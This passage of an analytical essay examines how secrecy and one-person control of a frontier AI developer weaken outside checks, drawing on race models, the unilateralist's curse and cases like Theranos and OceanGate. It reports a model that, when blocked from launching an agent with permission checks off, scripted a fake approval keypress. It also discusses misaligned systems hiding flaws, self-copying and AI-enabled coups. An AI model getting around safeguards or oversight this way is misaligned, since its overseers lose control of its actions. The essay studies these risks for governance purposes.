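# Secrecy by a lone developer as a risk factor in frontier AI work

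## What lone-developer secrecy means and which checks it removes

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Laws often define it by the amount of computation used in training. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Few companies build models on this scale. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a model usually spends months inside the company, where staff test it, refine it and often use it for work, before it goes on sale.

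*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. That leaves out models a company still uses for its own research after customers can buy them. To include these, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does work such as AI research or training-data generation for its developer, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The wider definition is more useful here, so "internal deployment" will mean use of a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or do AI research, whether or not the company ever releases it. "Deployment" on its own will mean making a model available outside the company.

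Writers on frontier AI discuss internal deployment, secret projects and small groups, but "lone developer" is not a standard term. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns of a company where a few dozen people assess whether the newest system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their concerns to take seriously. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers the risk that "a very small group, or just a single person" might use AI to seize power.

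Here a lone developer is a person, or an organisation answering to one person, that can build and use a frontier model without outsiders being able to inspect or stop the work. This can include a company with thousands of employees. Probably no company fits the definition completely, since any firm that sells frontier models in Europe faces a regulator with the right to request access. It is better to treat the definition as one end of a scale and ask how close a given company is to it.

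### Four things a developer can hide

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom wrote that openness is "not a binary variable" and considered source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Four categories are enough to judge a lone developer's secrecy: the project's existence, the model's capabilities, its safety, and its technical details (weights, code and methods). Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

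A developer can hide some of these and show others. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that reached gold-medal level on the leading mathematics competition, and the company planned to hold it back for months, as AI Frontiers noted at the time. Outsiders knew that the model existed and knew one of its striking capabilities, but they could not run it.

The case for hiding technical details is strong. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't cut off the thief's access. AI Frontiers estimated that training runs were approaching $1 billion each in 2025, so stealing a finished model could look far cheaper than building one. Publishing the weights creates a similar problem. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even well-meant openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Oversight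 loses little when details are hidden from the public, because an examiner doesn't need a public copy. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the European rules for these models, can request access to them, including their source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

If only the developer sees its safety information (test results, incidents and the safeguards in force), only the developer can find the mistakes in it. Charnock and colleagues cite a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses, although Anthropic's own staff had presumably looked for weaknesses too.

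A detailed account of safeguards helps anyone who wants to get around them, conceivably including the model itself. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving summaries to the public and the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted examiners over secure channels. That seems right for most of the material. It also means that the effect of secrecy depends on who is kept from the information. A developer that withholds its safeguards from the public keeps the check if it shows them to a competent examiner, and removes it if it withholds them from the examiner too.

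Hiding a model's existence or abilities is harder to judge. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) grants that it provides some security through obscurity, and Bostrom thought that openness about capability might tighten the race between developers. But people can't prepare for an ability they have never heard of. For example, METR points out that people can distrust fake photographs if they know how convincing image generators have become. Hiding the whole project also prevents outsiders from asking any other questions about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this flaw in a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would have let officials request code, data and weights, but they would first have had to know which companies to investigate.

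AI Futures Project favours a similar division, in which the public would know what the latest systems can do, scientists could criticise the safety case (the developer's written argument that its system is safe enough), and the weights would stay secret.

### Secrecy and owner control

Owner control is the legal power of one person or a small group to decide what a company does by appointing and removing its directors. Secrecy concerns information rather than votes, so a company can have either one without the other.

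In 2024, Meta had one controlling owner but was fairly open. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, and the company published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A consortium of universities that published its model, data and test results would be open and have many owners. The Manhattan Project was secret but had no single owner. It answered to a chain of officials, though according to AI Futures Project it worked hard to stay hidden from Congress.

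Secrecy under one owner is difficult to document, but a leak in July 2025 gave a glimpse of it at Elon Musk's company xAI. A government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the company's internal language models, by AI Frontiers' count. Every large developer keeps unreleased models, so the number is not evidence of wrongdoing. The leak also doesn't show how far xAI's owner could act unchecked, and a lone developer needs both secrecy and the ability to act unchecked.

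### The checks an ordinary company meets

An external check is any person or body outside the owner's control that can learn of a danger and make the developer respond to it. A large company usually faces eight possible external checks.

| Candidate | What it needs to know | What it can do | First ordinary chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | The company's own test results and plans | Refuse approval, replace the chief executive | Training |
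| Investors | Risks that could cost them money | Withhold funds, vote, sue | A funding round, or release |
| Auditors | Records, systems and staff, which the company has to open to them | Decline to certify, report gaps | When the company or a law brings them in |
| Regulators | That the model exists, then test results and incidents | Demand documents and access, fine, restrict sale | Training if the law requires notice, otherwise release |
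| Courts | Evidence, and a claimant with a legal grievance | Order disclosure, halt conduct, award damages | When someone sues, usually after release |
| Journalists | A source, a leaked document or a product to try | Publish | Release, or a leak |
| Rival researchers | Access to the model, or enough detail to repeat a test | Find faults and publish them | Release |
| Staff who can leave and speak | What they see at work | Refuse, resign, report | Training |

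Several of these checks don't meet the definition if it is read strictly. Directors whom the owner can dismiss are not outside the owner's control, even if they are independent on paper. Journalists and rival researchers can learn of a danger but can't compel anyone to act on it, and an auditor's main power is to refuse to sign. In practice the checks work one after another. For example, an engineer talks to a reporter, the reporter publishes, a regulator demands the documents and a court enforces the demand.

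Owner control strips the directors of effective power and investors of most of theirs, since a minority shareholder may refuse new money or sue but cannot outvote the owner. Regulators, courts and the press keep all their powers. Secrecy leaves everyone's formal powers intact but hides the facts that would lead anyone to use them. Staff already know those facts, but they depend on the owner for their pay and often for their shares. With a lone developer, the only working checks are the staff and whatever the law forces the developer to report.

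### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in 2026, is a convenient example to follow because the company published dates. Anthropic is not a lone developer in the sense used here. It gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, so a lone developer would probably leave wider gaps than Anthropic did.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, signs of very strong general capabilities appeared during training. At that stage the staff running the training could act, and so could any directors they told. A European regulator can also get involved this early. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page on the EU's AI Act, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the Act's computation threshold, or once they know that it will. The law firm Steptoe, in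 *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), puts that threshold at 10²⁵ operations and adds that the notice can fall due before training ends. It is less clear how far such duties apply to a model kept in-house, and Kwon and Casper count ambiguous scope among the main gaps in the rules.

Anthropic was worried enough by what it saw in training to add a 24-hour block, which kept the first usable version of the model out of tools where it could run code and act on company systems. A small group ran about a dozen lines of testing on it in parallel, and research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. Internal deployment began on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic, the people involved in that decision were its own staff.

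The review missed some behaviours, and Anthropic reports that the most concerning ones emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Its monitoring caught an early version that tried to start a second AI agent with permission checks switched off. When the system blocked this, the model started the agent with normal checks and wrote a script that simulated the keypress approving the agent's requests. In less than 0.01% of its outputs, the model started an agent with looser permissions than the user likely intended. Only Anthropic's employees and the testers and partners it had invited were in a position to notice these cases.

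Outsiders who test the released product may not see the system the developer uses internally. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, in-house and may let internal systems change code or launch training runs.

California law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Mythos was officially announced six weeks after its first internal use, so the whole interval could have fallen between two summaries. Six weeks may also be shorter than usual, since AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced.

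Journalists learned of the model by accident on 26 March, thirty days into internal use. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said that early-access customers were already trying it. Small-scale deployment had therefore begun before the public knew about the model. California's legal definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a customer trial falls under that exclusion.

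On 7 April Anthropic announced a release to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and published the system card, of more than 240 pages. Rival researchers could then read the test results and question Anthropic's claims, but most could not run the model to repeat the tests. A general release would have let them do so, and would have added the other signals that Kwon and Casper list: user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. After a general release, investors can also see how the market judges the risk, and a customer who suffers harm has a basis for a lawsuit.

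A lone developer could follow the same path as far as internal deployment and stop there. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of advanced systems to stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use, and the checks that begin at release would never apply to those systems. Keeping a model internal also weakens some legal powers. In serious cases, the EU's AI Office may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but that does little about a model that was never on the market. The Office's powers to request information and access would be more useful, but only if it knew the model existed.

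## How secrecy and one-person control can raise or lower risk

METR lists three ways a model can do harm outside the company while it is still in internal deployment: a thief can take the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. Switching the model off ends misuse by staff, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

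Secrecy and owner control change the odds that someone notices a problem in time and can act on it, though they don't create these dangers. Secrecy also affects how hard rival developers race. Some of these effects reduce risk, and a lot depends on what the developer is hiding.

### Fewer people looking for errors

In an AI Futures Project essay on secret training, Daniel Kokotajlo expects a company that reaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) to hide it for months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown. Security rules would then leave only a few dozen people to check the system while the company is already using it to build its successor. They would miss some flaws, most of which could be fixed later. But some flaws lead a system to hide them, and one of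 those could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its checkers and has wide permissions. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the people in charge will believe the system is fine when it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those people wanted it to have.

His remedy includes monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers, and he expects it to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. How much that would help depends on how hard the flaw is to see. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it, four people working independently will miss it only 6% of the time, so more reviewers would add little. If each has a 1% chance, forty people will miss it 67% of the time and four hundred will miss it 2% of the time. Large numbers therefore matter mainly for subtle flaws, which are presumably the ones that worry him.

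Bostrom suggested that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. Developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He also saw that less conscientious outsiders could have the opposite effect by diluting the focus of an exceptionally careful and public-spirited team.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay raised a more practical problem. Competitors could use internal test results and model access to see which research directions work, raise money, and train their own models on the outputs. One commenter said that the companies that spend most on security may also be the ones that spend most on safety, in which case compulsory openness would hurt careful companies more than reckless ones. Someone replied that ten thousand monitored researchers are far fewer than the general public,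 and that misuse on that scale is a worry mainly in biology. That seems right about misuse, but it doesn't do much to address copying by competitors. The commenters' objection is a good reason to keep technical details closed and limit who can query the model, but a much weaker reason to withhold a safety case, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build anything.

### Staff who defer to the owner

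An owner's control can stop a company's existing reviewers from raising concerns. When everyone knows the owner wants to go ahead, a reviewer with doubts expects to lose the argument and perhaps her job, so she keeps quiet or softens her report. Her colleagues take her silence for agreement, and the owner sees no objections in the reports and concludes that the system has passed. Secrecy makes this worse because she can't check her concern with a friend at another company.

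A small calculation gives a feel for the size of the effect. Say that k reviewers examine a model with a fatal flaw. Each would find it with probability q, independently of the others, but with probability c they all defer to the owner. The flaw survives with probability

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ

The term c is the chance that all the reviewers stay silent out of deference, and the other term is the chance that they review honestly and all miss the flaw. With four reviewers who each have a 50% chance of finding it, the flaw survives 6.25% of the time if nobody defers. If there is a 40% chance that they all defer, it survives 43.75% of the time.

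Hiring more reviewers barely helps. Eight reviewers still miss the flaw 40.2% of the time, because the miss rate can never fall below c, the 40% chance of deference. With four reviewers, halving that chance to 20% lowers the miss rate to 25%. Adding one outside examiner instead, who has the same 50% chance of catching the flaw and doesn't answer to the owner, lowers it to about 22%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the formula leaves out a good deal:

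- Reviewers who share tools, training and assumptions tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit of a fourth or fifth reviewer is smaller than the formula implies.
- Deference is rarely all or nothing. One stubborn engineer can break it, and a team can also defer on half the issues.
- Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it, since an owner can hear the warning and carry on.
- Secrecy can lower q itself, if compartments keep reviewers from seeing the whole system.
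- False alarms don't appear at all, although a company that stops for every one of them has costs too.

The formula's biggest omission is that the owner may be the cautious one. A founder with a majority of the votes can halt a profitable project that ordinary shareholders would have continued, and in that case deference to the founder prevents harm. This is the best argument for founder control. Such control makes the outcome depend on one person's judgement, which could be better or worse than the judgement it overrides. It gives no reason for secrecy of any kind, because an owner can stop a project just as well when outsiders know about it.

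### Harm without warning

Suppose a company's unreleased model becomes very good at breaking into hospital computers. The company tells nobody, so hospitals and software makers have no special reason to fix security flaws faster. Then someone steals the model, or an employee misuses it, and outsiders get no warning before the attack. They may not recognise it as the work of an AI, which would delay the response further. METR also objects on moral grounds that such a developer exposes the public to a risk without its knowledge or consent.

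Attackers and competitors would also learn from an announcement that the capability is achievable. METR suggests borrowing a practice from computer security, where people who find an unknown software flaw usually tell those who can repair it before they tell everyone else. A developer could delay telling the public about a dangerous capability in the same way, but would still have to tell some of the people who could prepare for it.

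Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that the public would learn much or use it well. One thought AI progress was predictable enough for an outsider to guess what a company nine months ahead had achieved. An outsider may be able to guess the general direction, but defenders need details, such as which kinds of software a model can now attack. Another reader estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would, on balance, be bad for safety spending, and even at 20% the odds favour telling people.

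### A small group gaining power

In a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. AI systems able to do their work would remove the need to persuade them. The systems would obey whoever set their instructions, which under a single owner could be one person. Secrecy would keep outsiders from learning what the systems can do and from checking whose orders they would follow in a crisis.

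Kokotajlo imagines executives who never plotted to take power but made reckless decisions during development. They fear a trial if they give up control, so they ask their AI systems how to avoid one. He also expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the US president early. The president, who is best placed to stop the project, would then see anyone who exposed it as a traitor.

A coup attempt might also fail because a misaligned AI system takes power for itself. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the seizure, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check.

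A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that openness would change very little. The commenter argued that whoever decides the goals of a vastly superhuman system holds the power, and that if the developers went public, the government would probably take over and hold it instead. This could well be true once such a system exists, but publicity matters mostly before then, while legislators, judges and employees can still make a difference by refusing to cooperate.

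Bostrom argued that publishing code and methods makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits of AI, but also leaves more independent groups holding a dangerous technology and makes it harder for them to agree on limits. That could be catastrophic if attack turns out to be much easier than defence. He judged that the political effects of a closer race would increase existential risk overall, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. His argument supports keeping code and research methods closed, but it doesn't justify an owner hiding what the system is for or who controls it. Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals and governance.

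### The unilateralist's curse

Risk can come from too many people being able to act alone, as well as from too few having a say. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied groups whose members all want the common good and can each take the same risky step without anyone else's agreement. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. It takes only one member to act, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

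If a step has a true value of −1, and errors in judging that value are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly think the step worthwhile 15.9% of the time. Even if no agent is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, which is 29.2% for two agents, 49.9% for four and 57.8% for five.

The five agents can almost remove the problem by talking to each other. On the same assumptions, a majority vote would approve the step about 3% of the time. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the average, they would go wrong about 1% of the time. Agents who can't communicate can still protect themselves by requiring stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a case where the true value also varies at random around zero, again with a standard deviation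 of 1. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

Suppose five companies could each hand their AI research over to a system that isn't ready. If they work in secret, none of them learns that the other four considered the same step and held back, or why. They can't vote or pool their evidence. A cautious company would assume that it may be the most optimistic of the five and require stronger evidence that its system is ready. To decide how much stronger, it needs at least a rough idea of how many others could take the step, which secrecy makes hard to guess.

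The curse doesn't apply if only one developer can act, because then N is 1. It also doesn't describe an owner who overrules the staff. Giving the decision to one person prevents the curse, and the paper's example is a rule that the tallest member of the group decides. Such a rule would lower the error rate in the example above from 57.8% to 15.9%. An owner is therefore safer than five executives who can each launch the system alone, but much less safe than five who judge independently and vote. The curse also doesn't cover a company that goes ahead because it wants the money, since the model assumes good motives. The number of people deciding doesn't matter if they all rely on the same faulty test, because they will all be wrong together.

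The same arithmetic is also a problem for some remedies for secrecy. An employee can leak a secret alone, so the more employees know it, the more likely it is that one of them will publish it, whether or not that is wise. Similarly, the more bodies hold a veto, the more likely it is that one of them will block a good project. If five bodies can each block a project whose true value is +1, at least one will wrongly block it 57.8% of the time. That is a reason to be careful about how many outside bodies can stop a developer, though a mistaken delay is usually easier to repair than a mistaken launch.

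Critics have disputed how much the unilateralist's curse matters in practice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it isn't a flaw in collective action as such, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that their principle might not have improved the historical record, but suggested that people remember unilateral successes better than failures. They also discussed whistleblowers, whose colleagues with access to the same documents would mostly have voted against a leak. The vote might go differently if it included the people the secret affects. For an AI developer, that would mean the public, which makes the curse harder to use as an argument for secrecy.

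### When ignorance of rivals makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument for secrecy. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

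A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, and compare three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

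| Enmity (e) and weight of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The zeros are of little practical use. In 2013 the authors could say that AI groups knew almost nothing about their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A company running a frontier model in its own data centre knows far more. For a secretive developer, the relevant comparison is between knowing only its own capability and knowing everyone's.

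In the top row, secrecy lowers the risk by nine percentage points. A team that can't see its rivals' capabilities cuts corners only if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader will cut corners if the runner-up is close behind. In the middle row, with less enmity and a low µ, secrecy raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended more sharing where enmity and capability are low, and more secrecy where either is high. They added that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

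Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends heavily on whether the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck and measured how "decisive" a small lead is. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, openness is safer because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less hard.

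Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be decisive when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and the route ahead is clear. Building a larger version of a model that already works seems to fit that description fairly well, and a race in which the leader's AI speeds up its own research seems to fit it even better. So the case for hiding capabilities may be stronger for AI than their general result suggests. But AI companies don't stay ignorant of each other for long. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) more realistically assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities after a delay.

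*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives the racing idea some experimental support. In the study, 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between a safe move that took them one step forward and an unsafe move that took them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their preregistered predictions failed, so the result needs repeating. The experiment also didn't test secrecy, since players could follow the state of the race throughout. Hiding a rival's lead might have made players less likely to choose unsafe moves, or more likely if they imagined a larger lead.

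Rumours weaken the argument that secrecy slows the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the belief that a rival is months from a breakthrough can be destabilising, because governments will act on rumours when they lack facts. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse, but he changed his mind, mainly because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects China's government to find out through spying whatever the American public knows. If he is right on both points, hiding capabilities keeps the public uninformed without slowing rivals.

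Racing probably also causes secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it does, and that this makes the risks harder to debate in public. Some ways to end a race also require the leader to share discoveries, which it can't do if it keeps everything secret. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition, finds that a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

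### Time to pause, and methods that others could copy

Bostrom's case for closed development depends more on how close together rivals are than on what they know about each other. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks to its computing power and data. Suppose the leader's system works but needs another six months of safety work. A leader with a long lead can take that time, but one with several competitors just behind would lose first place, possibly to a team that skips the work. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. This argument supports secrecy about code, algorithms and scientific results. But secrecy helps only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and it prevents outsiders from telling whether the leader does.

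Guarding a model's weights and training methods protects against both theft and imitation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about an AI race, and the theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in every game. Games only show what the players find plausible, but this expectation is reasonable. A thief who gets a dangerous training method instead of the weights can repeat it and improve on it. Hiding the project's existence probably adds little protection against a foreign intelligence service.

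It is less clear whether safety research should be secret. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't give away too much other information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes two ways it could. Safety work can also advance capabilities, and researchers estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give a rival. Some safety information should therefore stay secret, but a developer should have to justify withholding each item.

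Bostrom had no firm verdict on openness about capabilities, but he thought the best policy for code and science could change over time. Results that a developer publishes long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread by then anyway, so publishing them early does little harm, and a project could start open and close later. But rivals won't trust such a project's openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, because they will know that it can withdraw the promise just when the benefits arrive.

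## What earlier secretive projects show

Five earlier projects give some evidence of how people behaved when they did dangerous work out of public view: a blood-testing company, a submersible operator, a scientist who edited human embryos, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Manhattan Project. Arguments about secrecy otherwise tend to rest on models or predictions of behaviour. The same questions apply to each project. What did the people in charge hide, who controlled the work, who else knew, which check failed, and how did the truth come out?

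### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The company built an analyser, the Edison, and began testing patients through Walgreens pharmacies in autumn 2013. According to *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld her fraud conviction, Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve of them on the Edison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, alleged in 2018 that Theranos ran another 50 to 60 tests on other manufacturers' machines, which its engineers had modified, and that it handled the remaining hundred or more with ordinary equipment or sent them to outside laboratories (SEC, 2018).

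Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, took steps to hide this. They had investors give blood in a room with a Theranos device and let them believe the device was analysing it. The device was actually running a "null protocol", which did no analysis, while staff tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

Nobody inside Theranos could overrule Holmes. The company had dual-class shares, some of which carried more votes than others. Knowledge at Wharton's *Lessons from Theranos* puts the ratio at 100 votes to one in her favour and says she had total control over who sat on the board.

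The laboratory staff knew a good deal. Erika Cheung, who joined straight from college, ran quality controls, giving a machine a sample with a known value and checking that it returned that value. She estimated that about one in four of these checks failed. Staff didn't use a failed device on patients, but Cheung reasoned that switching devices wouldn't help if something was wrong with the whole system. According to the Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?*, senior managers told her that nothing was wrong, and she was told to delete certain data points.

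Her colleague Tyler Shultz noticed a problem with Theranos's accuracy tests that matters more for AI. Laboratories must test standard samples to show that they are accurate. Theranos ran those samples on other manufacturers' machines while it ran patients' blood on the Edison, as Mark Pandori, one of its laboratory directors, later testified. The results looked reassuring because they came from the other manufacturers' machines. An outside examiner who tests only an AI company's public model could similarly mistake the results for evidence about its unreleased models.

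Tyler Shultz first complained to Holmes. He could also reach the board through his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who was a director. In NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022), Tyler recalls that George didn't believe him because Holmes had assured George that the company went beyond every regulatory standard. So at least one director heard the warning from his own grandson and checked it by asking Holmes, whose conduct was in question.

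Some outsiders had grounds for suspicion as well. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos answered technical questions evasively, and Pfizer did no meaningful business with it after 2008. That decision protected Pfizer but left everyone else no better informed. Holmes later put Pfizer's logo on a favourable report about the device and described it as independent validation.

Theranos repeatedly used trade secrecy as its defence. PBS's *On third day of testimony, Elizabeth Holmes admits mistakes but denies deception* reports Holmes's testimony that the company hid its use of ordinary machines to stop larger competitors from copying its modifications. After Shultz complained to regulators, the company accused him of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement, according to KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Was George Shultz' Grandson*, and he said it hired private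 investigators to follow him. Theranos also persuaded the federal laboratory regulator to black out much of an inspection report, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS releases Theranos letter, inspection report with more information*. The regulator later decided it had blacked out too much, and one newly visible passage showed that Theranos's own devices often failed accuracy requirements.

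Holmes's reason for secrecy may have been partly genuine, since getting a standard analyser to work on a tiny sample could be a real invention. But Theranos could have kept the modification secret while telling Walgreens and doctors which machine produced each result. AI companies can likewise keep technical details secret while sharing safety information.

Several people in turn helped expose Theranos. Shultz wrote to New York State's regulators under an alias, and he, Cheung and a former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, helped John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his reporting in late 2015. That autumn the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American laboratories, inspected Theranos without warning, partly in response to a complaint. Its inspectors could demand records, and CMS (2016) told the company that it had had no quality control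 procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, about eight months after it started testing Walgreens customers. CMS found five major failures, one serious enough to put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos sent a reply that cited attachments it hadn't included.

A later internal review found that every test the laboratory had reported from the Edison may have affected patients. One woman had received a false positive for HIV. Holmes kept her voting control until she settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying its allegations, according to the agency's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). By then the company had closed its laboratories. A jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and a separate jury convicted Balwani of both.

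### OceanGate's Titan

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, designed the vessel and piloted it. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing him and four others.

This case has more to do with one person's control than with secrecy. Owners of passenger submersibles usually hire a classification society, an independent body that reviews the design, inspects construction and returns for regular checks. Rush refused to do so, and OceanGate publicly defended the decision in a 2019 blog post, arguing that bringing outsiders up to speed on each new idea would slow innovation. Passengers signed a waiver stating that no regulator had approved the vessel. But they couldn't see the engineering evidence, and few of them could have judged it.

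David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, did see some of that evidence. In January 2018 he reported that the company hadn't scanned the hull for hidden flaws and that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres, about a third of the wreck's depth. OceanGate dismissed him and later sued him for disclosing confidential information. Lochridge asked the federal workplace safety agency for whistleblower protection, but the case moved slowly, and he dropped it when he and the company settled. Other submersible experts wrote to Rush that year to warn him about skipping classification, but they had no power to stop him.

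Lochridge's report didn't predict the 2023 accident, in which a different hull failed. OceanGate had replaced the hull he worried about after finding a crack in it. But the company seems to have treated the second hull much as it had the first. PortNews, summarising the official investigation, lists an uncertified hull, structural anomalies on earlier dives that nobody investigated, and winter storage that probably weakened the structure.

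The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations. The board's chair called the deaths preventable. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) notes that the report singled out Rush, who had received repeated warnings. The investigators also criticised the rules for novel submersibles and the government's handling of Lochridge's complaint, a specific warning that a regulator received five years before the accident and didn't follow up in time.

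Rush also staked his own life on his judgement. Sharing the danger protects against indifference but not overconfidence, because a person who believes that the danger is tiny will accept it for himself as readily as for his passengers. This weakens the argument people sometimes make that the head of an AI company can be trusted to be careful because a catastrophe would kill them too.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

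In June 2017 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui met couples with fertility problems in Shenzhen and asked them to join an experiment. He wanted to edit their embryos with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, and use the embryos to start pregnancies. Scientists broadly agreed that the method wasn't ready for changes that children could inherit. The public first heard of the experiment in November 2018, after twin girls had been born.

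He Jiankui led the project himself, but he needed outside approval from a medical ethics committee. The Scientist reported that he had forged the ethics review, which could work only if nobody contacted the committee that had supposedly issued it.

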